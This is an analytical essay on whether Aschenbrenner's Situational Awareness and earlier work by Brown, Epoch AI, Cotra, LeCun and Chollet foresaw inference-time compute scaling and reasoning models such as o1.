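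To measure the trade-off between training and search, Jones took snapshots of models trained on the 9×9 board and varied only how much they searched during play. All of them had trained with a search of 64 positions, or nodes, per move, and he tested them with between 1 and 512. As search increased, playing strength rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. He then worked out the least search needed to reach a given strength at each level of training compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the search by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one node.

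The 1.2 orders of magnitude in Aschenbrenner's calculation are the base-10 logarithm of 15, which is about 1.2. But going from 1 node to 512 covers only 2.7 orders of magnitude, and Aschenbrenner applied the rate to 4. Even if language models had behaved exactly like Hex programs, he would have been extrapolating well past Jones's data, in the direction where each program's curve flattens.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to be much cheaper than computation in training. He explained that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network for every position it might meet. He said the smooth relationship between compute and strength might be peculiar to Hex, and he didn't claim it would hold for language.

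Jones credits the idea of testing the trade-off to Jared Kaplan, the lead author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models. His acknowledgements also thank Jan Leike, who later led an OpenAI safety team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Aschenbrenner worked on that team. So in 2021, people close to the centre of language-model research were already asking how far test-time compute could replace training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) used Jones's measurements to show that its formula could accurately extrapolate a Hex program's strength as its search grew. Researchers had begun to treat test-time compute as having its own scaling law, though only in a game.

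### What Brown said in 2023

In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview published on 9 February, Brown applied all this to language models. (FAIR is Meta's AI research laboratory.) He said researchers were working hard to scale up training while "the inference cost is still fixed", and that a way to use extra computation at inference time would bring "huge, huge gains". The methods that worked in poker and Go were specific to those games, he said, and the open question was whether anyone could find a truly general one.

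Brown made the economic argument on the No Priors podcast in the same month. He said a leading model cost perhaps $50 million to train, and he expected a $500 million model within a year or two. He thought a government or one of the largest companies might spend $5 billion, but $100 billion did not seem realistic to him, which left room to scale training by about two orders of magnitude. Answering a question cost only about a penny. Brown asked what would happen if a model took an hour to answer instead of a second, and called this a "whole other dimension" that people were not yet scaling.

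This is very close to Aschenbrenner's distinction between making each token better and learning to use more of them, but Brown arrived at it differently. Aschenbrenner worried that developers would run out of text to train on, while Brown told No Priors that he did not think data was clearly the bottleneck and that cost would limit training first.

Brown was more cautious about how to do it. He thought chain of thought had been shockingly effective for such a simple idea, but he saw it as replaying the kind of reasoning the model had found in human writing. He wondered whether a model could improve its reasoning at each step instead of just continuing it. When the host asked which direction was most promising, he called that "the trillion dollar question" and said there was no clear answer yet.

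Five months later he moved to OpenAI. He announced the move in the thread that gave the AlphaGo Zero figures, and wrote there that he would try to make the methods from games truly general. He thought success might one day produce language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4. He accepted that answers might also cost 1,000 times more, but asked how much people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also suggested spending $1 million on inference for safety research, to see what a future model might be able to do.

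From July 2023, anyone who followed the field on Twitter could know that OpenAI had hired one of the leading researchers on search in games to apply search to language models. This is strong evidence that the goal was public knowledge eleven months before Aschenbrenner's essay, but weaker evidence about whether people expected the researcher to reach it soon.

### Epoch AI's exchange rates

In the same month, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) published *Trading off compute in training and inference*, the most systematic treatment of the question before o1. They wrote it for Epoch AI, the research group whose compute estimates Aschenbrenner later used. They began by comparing the compute used in training and inference. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations and one pass through the finished model took about 3 × 10¹¹, so training used as much compute as a trillion passes. A developer could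 use many times more compute on each answer and still use far less in total than training did, as long as it didn't have to answer too many people.

They considered five techniques. Two of them make answers cheaper by spending more on training. A developer can train a smaller model on more text than usual, or prune a model, which means deleting its least important weights and retraining what is left. The other three spend more on the answer:

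| Technique | Extra inference compute | Training compute it can replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search, in weaker Hex programs | 1.6 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| Many samples, few submissions allowed | 1.45 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| Many samples, every answer cheap to check | up to 6 OOMs | 3 to 4 OOMs |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

The row for Hex comes from their own replication and extension of Jones's experiment. They found that the exchange rate depends on how good the program is. Strong programs could save 1.6 OOMs of training with only 1.1 OOMs of extra search, though the trade-off vanished at perfect play. Weak programs needed 1.6 OOMs of extra search for each OOM of training saved, a worse rate than the 1.2 that Aschenbrenner would use a year later. At the weak programs' rate, his 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth 2.5 OOMs of training instead of 3.3.

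The two rows for sampling use results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs for coding competitions. If AlphaCode can submit only ten of its attempts, it has to select the ones most likely to be correct, and extra samples soon stop helping. If it can test every attempt automatically, one correct program among a million is enough. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore estimated that developers could usefully increase inference compute by about six orders of magnitude on tasks where solutions can be tested automatically. They named hacking and chip design as economically important examples and expected few others.

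They stated low confidence in the figure of six orders of magnitude, which they acknowledged was the weakest number in the report. To reach it, they had extended their fitted curve over twice the range of the data. They had also found that in Minerva, a Google model trained for mathematics, the gain from more samples levelled off even when one correct answer among the samples counted as success. For most tasks they expected a trade-off of one or two orders of magnitude on each side, or two to three if a developer combined techniques that worked in different ways.

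Even two orders of magnitude was a large claim. Villalobos and Atkinson noted that this was about the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a developer could use GPT-4 to imitate, on some tasks, a model larger than any in existence. Aschenbrenner made the same comparison between GPT generations eleven months later, with a larger figure.

They also described the consequences well before he did. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people has a strong reason to keep each answer cheap, so they expected the public to get low-inference versions of the leading models. More capable versions would run at a small scale for the company's own staff or a few customers. Companies might use those versions to speed up their own AI research, and anyone testing a model for dangerous abilities would have to take them into account.

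Villalobos and Atkinson did not estimate a trade-off for chain of thought, the technique that mattered, partly because they found little data and partly because they saw it as something a developer either used or didn't. They found no way to increase it gradually, which reasoning models later made possible. Aschenbrenner had no data either, but his table of tokens and working time treated the length of thinking as a quantity that could keep growing, so he anticipated this development better than the specialists did.

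The study by Snell and colleagues on how best to use test-time compute came out in August 2024, two months after the essay, so it isn't evidence of what Aschenbrenner might have read. But its authors were at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, and they probably began before June, so interest in the question extended beyond OpenAI. They found that whether extra compute is better used in training or at test time depends on how many questions a developer expects to answer with the model, which fits the reasoning in the Epoch report.

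### What people inside OpenAI knew

Aschenbrenner could have drawn on more than published work. He worked at OpenAI until April 2024, and he writes that the essay uses public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk among people who work on AI in San Francisco.

Brown told Latent Space that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning for reasoning when he and Sutskever discussed timelines in late 2021. After joining the company, Brown read internal documents from 2022 and earlier and was impressed by how clearly Sutskever had seen what it would need. The podcast's hosts mentioned a rumour that the early project was code-named GPT-Zero, which Brown did not confirm.

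Brown says the turning point came around October or November 2023, when he became convinced that OpenAI had "very conclusive signs of life". Aschenbrenner was at the company then.

In November 2023, during the few days in which OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then took him back, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a project called Q* (pronounced Q-star). According to its sources, the model could solve grade-school math problems, and some people at OpenAI thought this was a significant step. Reuters could not verify the model's abilities.

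The report prompted many guesses, some of them good. Willison (2023), in a blog entry of 1 December, quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying that language models failed badly at fairly simple puzzles that require trying something and backtracking, such as colouring a graph, unless they had seen something very similar in training. Howard mentioned a theory that Q* was an attempt to overcome this limit. Other people discussing the report online thought it obvious that some kind of search or self-play would eventually work for language models, and that only the details were worth knowing.

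Aschenbrenner's list of the skills that models lacked, which put error correction first, therefore repeated a diagnosis that outsiders were making six months earlier. Reuters named the project's successor, Strawberry, in July 2024, too late to have influenced the essay, but the report could have influenced anyone who wrote about reasoning in the two months before o1.

It is unclear how much Aschenbrenner himself knew. Sutskever, to whom he dedicated the essay, co-led his team, and it would be surprising if he had heard nothing. But his remarks to Patel do not sound as if he had seen a nearly finished model, since o1-preview came out before the earliest date he gave. Public evidence does not show whether he did not know how far the project had got or was being discreet about his former employer.

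The answer affects how much his success should count in his favor. In Maher's coin-toss case, the successful predictor earns trust by having a method. Someone who gets the tosses right because a friend has seen the coin has good sources, which are useful for learning what somebody already knows, such as whether OpenAI has a promising result. Such sources help much less in predicting whether AI will be able to do a researcher's job in 2027, because nobody in San Francisco knew that either.

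### Saying it and building it

The best reply to this case is that researchers had said many things would work, and most did not. Members of the o1 team convincingly describe how uncertain inference-time scaling looked to them.

Hunter Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. He told Sequoia Capital that he began with less conviction than Brown. His group had built several specialised systems, and then a model it trained with the new method outscored them all. When the researchers read the model's reasoning, they saw it get stuck, identify its mistake and look for another approach. Lightman had waited a long time to see this and had come to doubt he would, because a language model just predicts one token after another.

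Ilge Akkaya, who had been at OpenAI for five and a half years, first expected robotics to lead to general AI. She said the reasoning approach was not obvious to her for a very long time. Even Brown, who had wanted models to think for longer since before he joined, did not know how to make them do it well. He and his colleagues had long discussions about how to get a model to recognise its mistakes. Eventually they tried just having it think for longer, as a baseline for comparing cleverer ideas, and the abilities they wanted appeared almost by themselves.

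Brown told Latent Space that many OpenAI researchers valued the work on reasoning and reinforcement learning because it would make better use of scarce data, rather than mainly as a way to scale test-time compute. Even after the first good results, people argued about how much of the company's limited computing power to move from other projects. One colleague, who thought OpenAI was exaggerating the importance of its reasoning models, left for a competing lab before the release. He changed his mind when o1 came out and his new employer redirected its research towards such models.

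These recollections come from people with some interest in making the achievement sound difficult, and they were recorded after o1 had succeeded. The interviews from February 2023 are better evidence because nobody could have shaped them to fit the result. They agree with the later accounts, though, since Brown called the method an open research question before he had any results and still said afterwards that it had been one.

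Dubach claims that test-time compute was not yet the consensus in the laboratories in June 2024. He is right that researchers disagreed about how important it was and, until late 2023, about whether it would work. But if he means that the idea was unusual, he is wrong, because Brown and Epoch had published its main elements a year earlier, including the analogy with games and estimates of the gain. Epoch's report also had a better account of who could afford it.

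Jones, Brown and Epoch's researchers had said what more thinking might be worth, but not when language models would learn to do it. Aschenbrenner added a range of dates, and he was more specific than any of them about the kind of training that might work. He supported both judgements mostly by analogy, so they rest on less evidence than the claims he shared with other researchers.

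## The case that most short-timeline writing absorbed it afterwards

Brown and Aschenbrenner both wrote about test-time compute before o1, but two writers do not represent the whole literature. On another view of the record, most forecasters had not modelled the kind of progress that led to o1, and they fit it into their accounts later. This was easy to do, because Aschenbrenner's word "unhobbling" covers nearly any improvement to an already pretrained model.

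### Long tasks as a training cost

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was one of the most discussed timeline forecasts of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Biological Anchors*, mentions a "small cottage industry" of people summarizing the report.

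Cotra begins with the human brain. She estimates that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, which is the work it does in the time a person takes to think for one second. To find out how much compute it would take to train such a model, she multiplies three numbers:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations per subjective second. H is the effective horizon, roughly how long a trainer has to watch the model to tell a better version from a worse one. N is the number of such stretches the model needs to learn from, and it grows with the model's size.

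Her example is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Her scaling rule, N = 1,700 × parameters^0.8, gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ stretches. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she prices at $200 million. Her printed formula has the operations figure where the parameter count belongs, but the total is right for 3 billion parameters. If the model needed a horizon of a day instead of an hour, training would cost 24 times as much, or about $4.8 billion.

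Cotra thought a transformative model's horizon could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several years, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so this range alone is enough to explain the gap between her lowest and highest median estimates of training compute, 10³¹ and 10³⁸ operations.

In this framework, a model that can work on something for a long time takes more compute to train. Compute during use appears only as the speed at which the finished model thinks. The formula doesn't let a weaker model compensate by thinking longer, so a forecaster who relied on it had no reason to expect the relationship OpenAI plotted between o1's accuracy and the compute it used to answer.

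### How close Cotra came

Cotra comes closer to the idea when she explains why the horizon might be shorter than it looks. She points out that people usually reach big decisions through short steps they can put into words. A founder might explain selling a company by saying that the offer was more than the company was worth, because it would need many more users to justify that price and the founder has no idea how to get them. Trainers might teach a model to take steps like these, string them together "in a long chain of deductive logic or a large tree search", and then train the model to imitate the result. Cotra compares this to AlphaZero and to a proposal by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers.

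This is a good description of a long chain of thought, written before Wei and colleagues showed that such reasoning could improve a language model's answers. But in Cotra's version the slow reasoning is a teaching method, and the finished model learns to produce the same conclusions directly. OpenAI trained o1 to reason slowly every time it answers, which is why its answers cost more and why developers can improve them by paying for more reasoning.

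Another of Cotra's reasons fits o1 better. She suggests that the long-range part of a skill may be simple, so that a model needs few long examples to learn it. She imagines an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Walking is difficult, but the agent gets immediate feedback on it. "Keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test but is trivial once learned. She treats the effective horizon as an average of the two horizons, weighted by how much there is to learn at each. If the long-range part is one thousandth of the whole, the average is (999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,000, or about 11 steps. She also mentions OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which played very well with a horizon of about two minutes because its quick tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

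Aschenbrenner made much the same argument four years later about the few skills that models lacked for long projects. DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero supports both arguments.

Cotra also imagined a model spending a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem before a human overseer gave it feedback. DeepSeek similarly rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers, but a program checked them and the attempts were much shorter. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, R1-Zero's longest possible response was about 11 hours of thinking. Cotra included the theorem example, which she considered the compute-intensive case, to show how long a horizon might be.

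Cotra therefore deserves some credit for describing, among several possibilities, how a model might learn to reason at length. She did not predict that a finished model would gain from more computation per answer, and she gave no size or date for such a gain. She also wasn't a short-timeline forecaster in 2020, when her median year for developers being able to afford transformative AI was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

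### Forecasts that came closer

At least one writer with short timelines did see inference-time scaling coming. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) is a year-by-year story of AI progress. By the middle of the decade, its developers have turned from making models bigger to making them run longer before they answer, using groups of cooperating model calls that he calls bureaucracies. Kokotajlo was writing about general language models, and he got the timing of the change roughly right. He did not say how much a given amount of extra running time would help, and his bureaucracies are closer to the software that now surrounds reasoning models than to o1's single chain of thought. Still, he published this three years before Aschenbrenner's essay.

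Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI might take off allows extra runtime compute to replace some training compute, a trade-off that Cotra's formula leaves out. But this is an adjustable assumption in an economic model, which is very different from a forecast that someone would soon find a way to make the trade-off with language models.

These examples are consistent with a weaker version of the view, that some forecasters had the idea but it had little effect on the calculations behind the best-known dates. Cotra calculated her dates from training compute, and Aschenbrenner's count of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude doesn't include longer thinking.

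### A word that fits almost anything

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness, lists six kinds of unhobbling that developers had already achieved: training on human ratings, chain of thought, scaffolding (software that has several model calls plan, propose and criticise), tools, longer context, and other improvements made after pretraining. These have little in common except that they make a model more useful without simply scaling up its pretraining. Longer context is an odd fit even here, because developers generally build it into a new model instead of unlocking it in an existing one.

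Unhobbling is such a broad category that it would have fitted almost any outcome. If the big advance of 2024 had been memory, and attempts to train models to reason had failed, Aschenbrenner's admirers could have called memory a successful unhobbling. He does say the general claim would fail if developers ended up with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. But that would require nearly every item on his list to disappoint, and he gives no date for any of them.

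This objection applies to anyone who gives Aschenbrenner credit for unhobbling in general, as the AGI Friday reviewer did in 2025, but not to the overhang passage, which names one change, the kind of training that might produce it and its estimated size.

Summaries and reviews of the essay also treated test-time compute differently. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* accurately describes it as giving models more time or more tokens to think before they have to answer. *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts it under physical compute instead, and its example is running many copies of a model that debate and delegate to one another. Another reviewer devoted a section to unhobbling and mentioned chain of thought, longer context and scaffolding, but never longer thinking. Zvi did single out the overhang, so an attentive reader could find it, but someone could also be persuaded by unhobbling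 in general without expecting anything like o1.

After o1 came out, writers could use it to support the wrong part of the argument. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, explains Aschenbrenner's reasoning that another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably produce models better than people with PhDs. It then supports this by quoting the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's claim that o1 can already solve some PhD-level problems, and goes on to ask what it would take to increase effective compute by five more orders of magnitude. A reader would reasonably conclude that o1 was a point on Aschenbrenner's compute line. But OpenAI credited o1's improvement to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so o1 was mostly evidence about something his graph did not include.

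### Whether unhobbling has a unit

A critic who doubts that AGI is near objected that Aschenbrenner uses "order of magnitude" for three different things: the compute that goes into a model, improvements in algorithms (including unhobbling), and the model's abilities. Only the first is straightforward to measure, so the critic considered the combined total a storytelling device. The critic also thought unhobbling let Aschenbrenner avoid being wrong. Aschenbrenner says GPT-4 is roughly as smart as a smart high-school student, and if someone names something high-school students can do that GPT-4 can't, he can reply that GPT-4 is hobbled.

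A commenter defended the unit. Researchers can count the operations used in training. They can measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. They can estimate the effect of unhobbling by asking how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The commenter agreed that this last estimate is rough, but argued that something real can be hard to measure. The critic accepted that techniques like chain of thought make models better, but asked why anyone should expect such gains to keep growing exponentially.

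The commenter's definition is sound, and it works when there is a larger model to compare with, as in Aschenbrenner's example of training on human ratings. That training made up for a hundredfold difference in model size, so by that definition it was worth at least 2 orders of magnitude.

Converting gains into orders of magnitude works much less well for o1. To convert its lead over GPT-4o on the AIME, researchers would need to know how much more pretraining would get a model like GPT-4o to the same score without long reasoning, and in September 2024 nobody had such a model. The answer would also depend on the test. The two models were less than three points apart on MMLU, which would translate into much less compute. Epoch AI's survey of similar techniques, which Situational Awareness cites, found that they were typically worth 5 to 30 times more compute on many benchmarks, or 0.7 to 1.5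 orders of magnitude. That is a wide range for techniques that researchers had already tested.

The question about exponential growth is harder to answer. A developer can teach a model to write out its reasoning only once. After that, the reasoning can get longer, but each further gain takes more compute, and eventually an answer isn't worth the price. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point in an addendum, writing that unhobblings "are likely finite", so he has less reason to extrapolate them than hardware spending.

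Aschenbrenner forecast what would happen next better than the critic did. The critic thought scaffolding and chain of thought could improve existing models only a little more, and doubted that further training would unlock any ability that mattered for AGI. Whether o1's reasoning matters for AGI is still debatable, but it was far more than a small improvement. The critic was right, however, that Aschenbrenner had no good way to quantify his forecast.

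### An audit that found what it was looking for

In mid-2025, an analyst checked the essay's forecasts against public data and reached a favourable verdict overall. The analyst estimated that unhobbling had added about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 0.5 that the analyst attributes to Aschenbrenner. His chapter on unhobbling gives no annual rate. It describes the gains only as at least roughly as large as those from compute and algorithms, so the 0.5 figure is a fair but loose reading.

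The analyst sorted results published between June 2024 and May 2025 into two groups. Techniques applied in training, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning, typically improved results on a task by a factor of 2 to 5. Techniques applied while the model answers, such as tools, document retrieval and loops that let it act repeatedly, added another factor of 1 to 3 when they worked and sometimes made results worse. The analyst said that combining the median effects gave 0.56, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9 to allow for failures, overlaps and differences between tasks.

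It is hard to get 0.56 from those ranges. Their midpoints, 3.5 and 2, multiply to 7, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. Geometric midpoints, which suit multipliers better, give about 5.5, or 0.74. The analyst must have applied an unexplained discount, and the published figure is almost exactly in the middle of the band.

The factors themselves are also a problem, as with R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME. The audit used a figure of 71.0%, a little below the 77.9% mentioned earlier, and counted the rise from 15.6% as a 4.5-fold jump. But a 4.5-fold rise in score doesn't imply a 4.5-fold rise in effective compute. A model that starts at 50% can at most double its score, while one that starts at 1% can improve tenfold by getting a few more questions right. Converting a change in scores into effective compute requires knowing how scores on that test rise with training compute, and the audit has no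 such curve. The analyst called both the conversion and the way the gains were combined unrigorous.

Even if the conversion were sound, the band would be too wide to confirm much, because almost any year in which AI companies made some progress on their models after pretraining would have landed within it. A gain of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year multiplies effective compute by 1.6 each year, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by almost 8. Over the four years of Aschenbrenner's forecast, the low figure compounds to a factor of about 6, which would be a modest help, and the high one to about 4,000, roughly the whole jump in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

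The audit also fits poorly with the overhang estimate. Aschenbrenner wrote only that GPT-4 could use "hundreds" of tokens coherently. If that means 300, R1-Zero's maximum response of 65,536 tokens is about 220 times as long, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. At the Hex exchange rate he borrowed, this would be equivalent to nearly 2 orders of magnitude of training compute. Few responses would have reached the maximum, but even a response a tenth as long would be equivalent to about 1.1 orders of magnitude, which is above the top of the audit's band. That gain would come from a single unhobbling within a year of the essay. Either the exchange rate was too generous for language models or the audit missed much of the gain. The audit therefore can't confirm both that unhobbling was adding half an order of magnitude a year and that the overhang was as large as Aschenbrenner thought.

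### The rest of the list

Longer thinking was one of several improvements Aschenbrenner expected developers to make. He also listed computer use, onboarding (giving a model the background that a new employee picks up), long-term memory, work beyond short exchanges, and personalisation to the user or company.

Aschenbrenner called computer use "perhaps the most straightforward" of the three main changes he expected, and thought models that handle both images and text would let developers solve it in one go. In January 2025, seven months after the essay, OpenAI published results for an agent that operates a web browser. The agent completed 87% of the tasks on one benchmark of website use and 58% on another. He was right that computer use was coming soon, though developers did not solve it in one go.

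By 2026, models were also doing much more than exchanging short messages, as the running times in Brown's slides show. Aschenbrenner expected this, but it hardly counts as a separate success. He linked long independent projects to test-time compute, so a model that could think for longer would satisfy both items.

Memory and personalisation have arrived mostly as product features. The documentation of ThoughtSpot, a company that makes data-analysis software, describes an assistant that remembers what each user means by a word (ThoughtSpot's *LLMs.txt directory*). If a user says that "my accounts" means 30 large customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the assistant filters the data that way from then on. It can also remember that "performance" means one thing for sales data and another for customer support. This is a useful part of what a new employee learns in the first month, but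 the documentation shows only that the feature exists, not how well it works.

*The Future of Personal AI* (March 2026) gives a less favourable account. It describes personalisation as still split between separate tools and reliant on short-term behavioural signals, which are a poor guide to what people want in the long run. The article argues for a shared protocol to fix this, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its description is consistent with personalisation that works inside one product and does not carry over to the next.

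Aschenbrenner thought that very long context might solve the onboarding problem, because a model could read a company's documents and message history before starting work. Sequoia Capital interviewed people from Engram, a start-up that sells memory for AI systems, and one of them expected that storing everything and having the model reread it would be expensive and would confuse the model without "major, major breakthroughs". Engram benefits if customers believe this, but it says it is working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, whose products hold years of other people's work. Those companies would have little use for Engram's product if long context had already solved the problem.

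Aschenbrenner's predictions about longer thinking and computer use therefore turned out well, while memory, personalisation and onboarding had made partial progress by 2026. This is a respectable record, but a list like this is easy to get partly right. If each of five items had an independent 50% chance of a breakthrough by 2026, the chance of at least one would be about 97%. Most of the list also took no special foresight to write, since anyone who used ChatGPT in 2024 could see that it forgot them between conversations and couldn't operate their computer.

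Aschenbrenner gave longer thinking its own table and an exchange rate, and he attempted nothing similar for memory or computer use, which are also on his list. That is a good reason to judge it separately and to give him more credit for it than for the others. But he did not write that it would arrive first or matter more than the rest. He expected computer use to be the easiest item, and OpenAI released that after reasoning.

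## The case that sceptics expected it too

Many people who doubted that AGI was close also thought models would have to spend much longer on hard questions, and some said so years before o1. On this view, expecting inference-time reasoning did not make anyone's timeline short, so having expected it is weak evidence about whether short timelines were right. The two sides mostly disagreed about how hard it would be to get models to reason this way.

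### Brown and Sutskever in late 2021

In late 2021, when Brown was still at Meta, Sutskever asked him over a meal how long he thought AGI would take. Brown said it was quite far away. He had seen in games how much it helped to let a program think before acting, but language models answered at once, and nobody knew a general way to change that.

Brown accepted that larger models would keep improving. He told Latent Space that a quadrillion dollars of training might even have produced superintelligence, but that the money would run out long before that. A quadrillion dollars is 20 million times the $50 million he later gave as the cost of a leading model.

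Sutskever agreed that pretraining would not be enough and that models needed some way to reason, but he thought finding one might not be so hard. Brown now says he was wrong to expect it to take a long time.

The June 2025 Latent Space interview has the fullest transcript of this story, but Brown had already told it in Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI Researcher Noam Brown Unpacks the Full Release of o1* (2024), recorded the day before the full o1 came out in December. According to TubeGraph, a site that summarises videos, Brown said then that he had expected AGI to take more than a decade, partly because models that kept getting smarter still struggled with tic-tac-toe. The problem he had thought would take at least ten years was largely solved in two or three.

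Both accounts date from after o1, so hindsight may have shaped them. Brown's side of the conversation has earlier support, because he told No Priors in February 2023 that general intelligence was still a long way off and that reasoning was the big thing missing. Sutskever's side depends on Brown's memory.

In the No Priors interview, Brown also said there was "a general recognition among AI researchers" that reasoning was a major weakness. He said this nineteen months before o1-preview, so it is better evidence than the meal that the belief was common. Not everyone shared it, though. Brown remembers that some people in 2021 were convinced that scaling pretraining would lead all the way to superintelligence, so some of the most optimistic people saw no need for inference-time reasoning.

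Brown's mistake about the date is understandable, because it is very hard to predict whether a missing idea will take one year or twenty to find. His six-player poker program cost under $150 to train, and he said somebody could have built it twenty years earlier if they had known the method.

Reasoning also needed a good enough model to start from, and researchers could see that coming. Brown told Latent Space that the same approach would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, just as a pigeon would not get much better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. Someone who expected pretraining to keep working therefore had reason to think reasoning would become possible soon.

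### LeCun's planning machine

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing critic of language models, wanted machines that plan. In slides for an April 2022 colloquium, LeCun (2022) listed learning to reason as one of three main challenges for AI. He wanted reasoning like the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", which is slow and deliberate, and he described it as going beyond the single pass of computation a neural network makes when it reacts to an input.

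He proposed treating reasoning and planning as energy minimisation. Energy is a score that is low when a possible outcome fits the system's knowledge and goals. The system uses a world model to predict what would happen after each action, and it searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest energy. Four choices at each of six steps give 4,096 possible plans, and ten steps give about a million. A practical system would not check them one by one, but it would still benefit from more computation on a harder task.

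LeCun developed the idea that June in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposed an architecture for agents that predict, reason and plan over several time horizons. In ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he compared the paper to saying that we need rockets and giving the basic principles, without the details of how to build one.

LeCun therefore deserves credit for saying in 2022 that intelligent machines would need to compute more on harder problems. But he wanted a new kind of system that plans using predictions about the world, whereas OpenAI got its gain from a language model that writes text one token at a time. Brown disagrees with LeCun that a separate world model is needed. He thinks language models already develop a world model as they get larger, just as they learn to understand other agents without anyone building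 that in.

### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the ARC benchmark to test whether a machine can handle problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet told Patel, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that average people scored about 85%. He thought a five-year-old could get more than half of them right.

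The interview took place in June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his essay. Chollet argued that language models succeed by storing an enormous number of patterns, and that a bigger model just stores more of them. Patel countered with a word problem from GSM8K. A class has 30 students, of whom a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? A model has to combine several calculations to get the answer, 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11.

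Chollet replied that a model can solve such a problem by finding the right template in its memory and putting in the new numbers. He was willing to call that reasoning, but he also described a much harder kind, which is building a new template from pieces of old ones when none of them fits. He calls this program synthesis, and he thinks ARC requires it because each puzzle is different.

Chollet said language models lacked the ability to adapt while working on a task. A model's weights normally stay fixed when it answers. Jack Cole, who had one of the best ARC results at the time, instead trained a fairly small model a little further on each test puzzle before it answered. Chollet said that such a model got 1% or 2% without this step, while Cole's had reached 35%. This was another way of using computation at test time, in this case to change the model itself.

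Patel told Chollet that many people who believed in scaling agreed with him that models would need adaptive computation, or some sort of reinforcement learning, to reason slowly. But he said they expected it to be a fairly simple addition to a large pretrained model. Chollet rejected that: "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything."

This exchange has the same structure as Brown's conversation with Sutskever, but it is better evidence. Patel recorded it three months before o1, so neither speaker could have adjusted what they said to fit the result.

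### Doubts about Aschenbrenner's timeline

Several people applied the same worry directly to *Situational Awareness* that summer. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether language models could do general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. It argued that if they could not, AGI was at least one significant breakthrough away and nobody should expect it just from following Aschenbrenner's straight lines.

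The evidence was mixed. Models were bad at planning how to rearrange a stack of coloured blocks, though larger models did better. When researchers disguised the same problem by renaming its objects and actions, even the largest models almost always failed. This suggested that they relied on familiar examples. However, the writer noted that some disguises were unfair. In one version an object could "feast" another object, which would confuse people too.

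The post also covers an argument for scaling from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who thought the problem might just be unreliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 15-step task only about 46% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 86% of the time. If they are right, better pretraining might be enough, without a separate breakthrough.

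The writer gave a 65% chance that the current architecture, with tools and supporting software, would eventually do original AI research. A commenter pointed out that a missing ingredient makes timelines more uncertain in both directions. If somebody finds it, a smaller model with it might compete with a much larger one without it, and AGI could arrive sooner than Aschenbrenner's trend lines imply.

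Another reader of *Situational Awareness* was more doubtful about the test-time compute argument, calling it both the weakest and the most essential part of Aschenbrenner's case for agents. Aschenbrenner wanted models to produce far more tokens without losing track, and the reader thought that "keeping them on track" just restated the original problem. The only real suggestion the reader found was the sentence about a small amount of reinforcement learning. The essay also said this would need a new kind of training, so the reader saw no reason to count on it. The objection was fair, because Aschenbrenner had described the goal much better than how to reach it.

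In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in Lawfare on 2 August 2024, Kannegieter argued that any AI able to replace human workers would have to reason about situations outside its training data, and that language models could not do this. For example, GPT-4 never scored above 10% on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. He also pointed out that the best score on the ARC benchmark was 43%.

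Kannegieter did not think chain of thought would solve the problem, because a model still has to choose the right intermediate questions and answer each one correctly. He also thought AlphaGo was a poor guide, because most tasks have no clear winner to train on. He said the obstacles could all be solved in principle, but that this would take new tools and more time.

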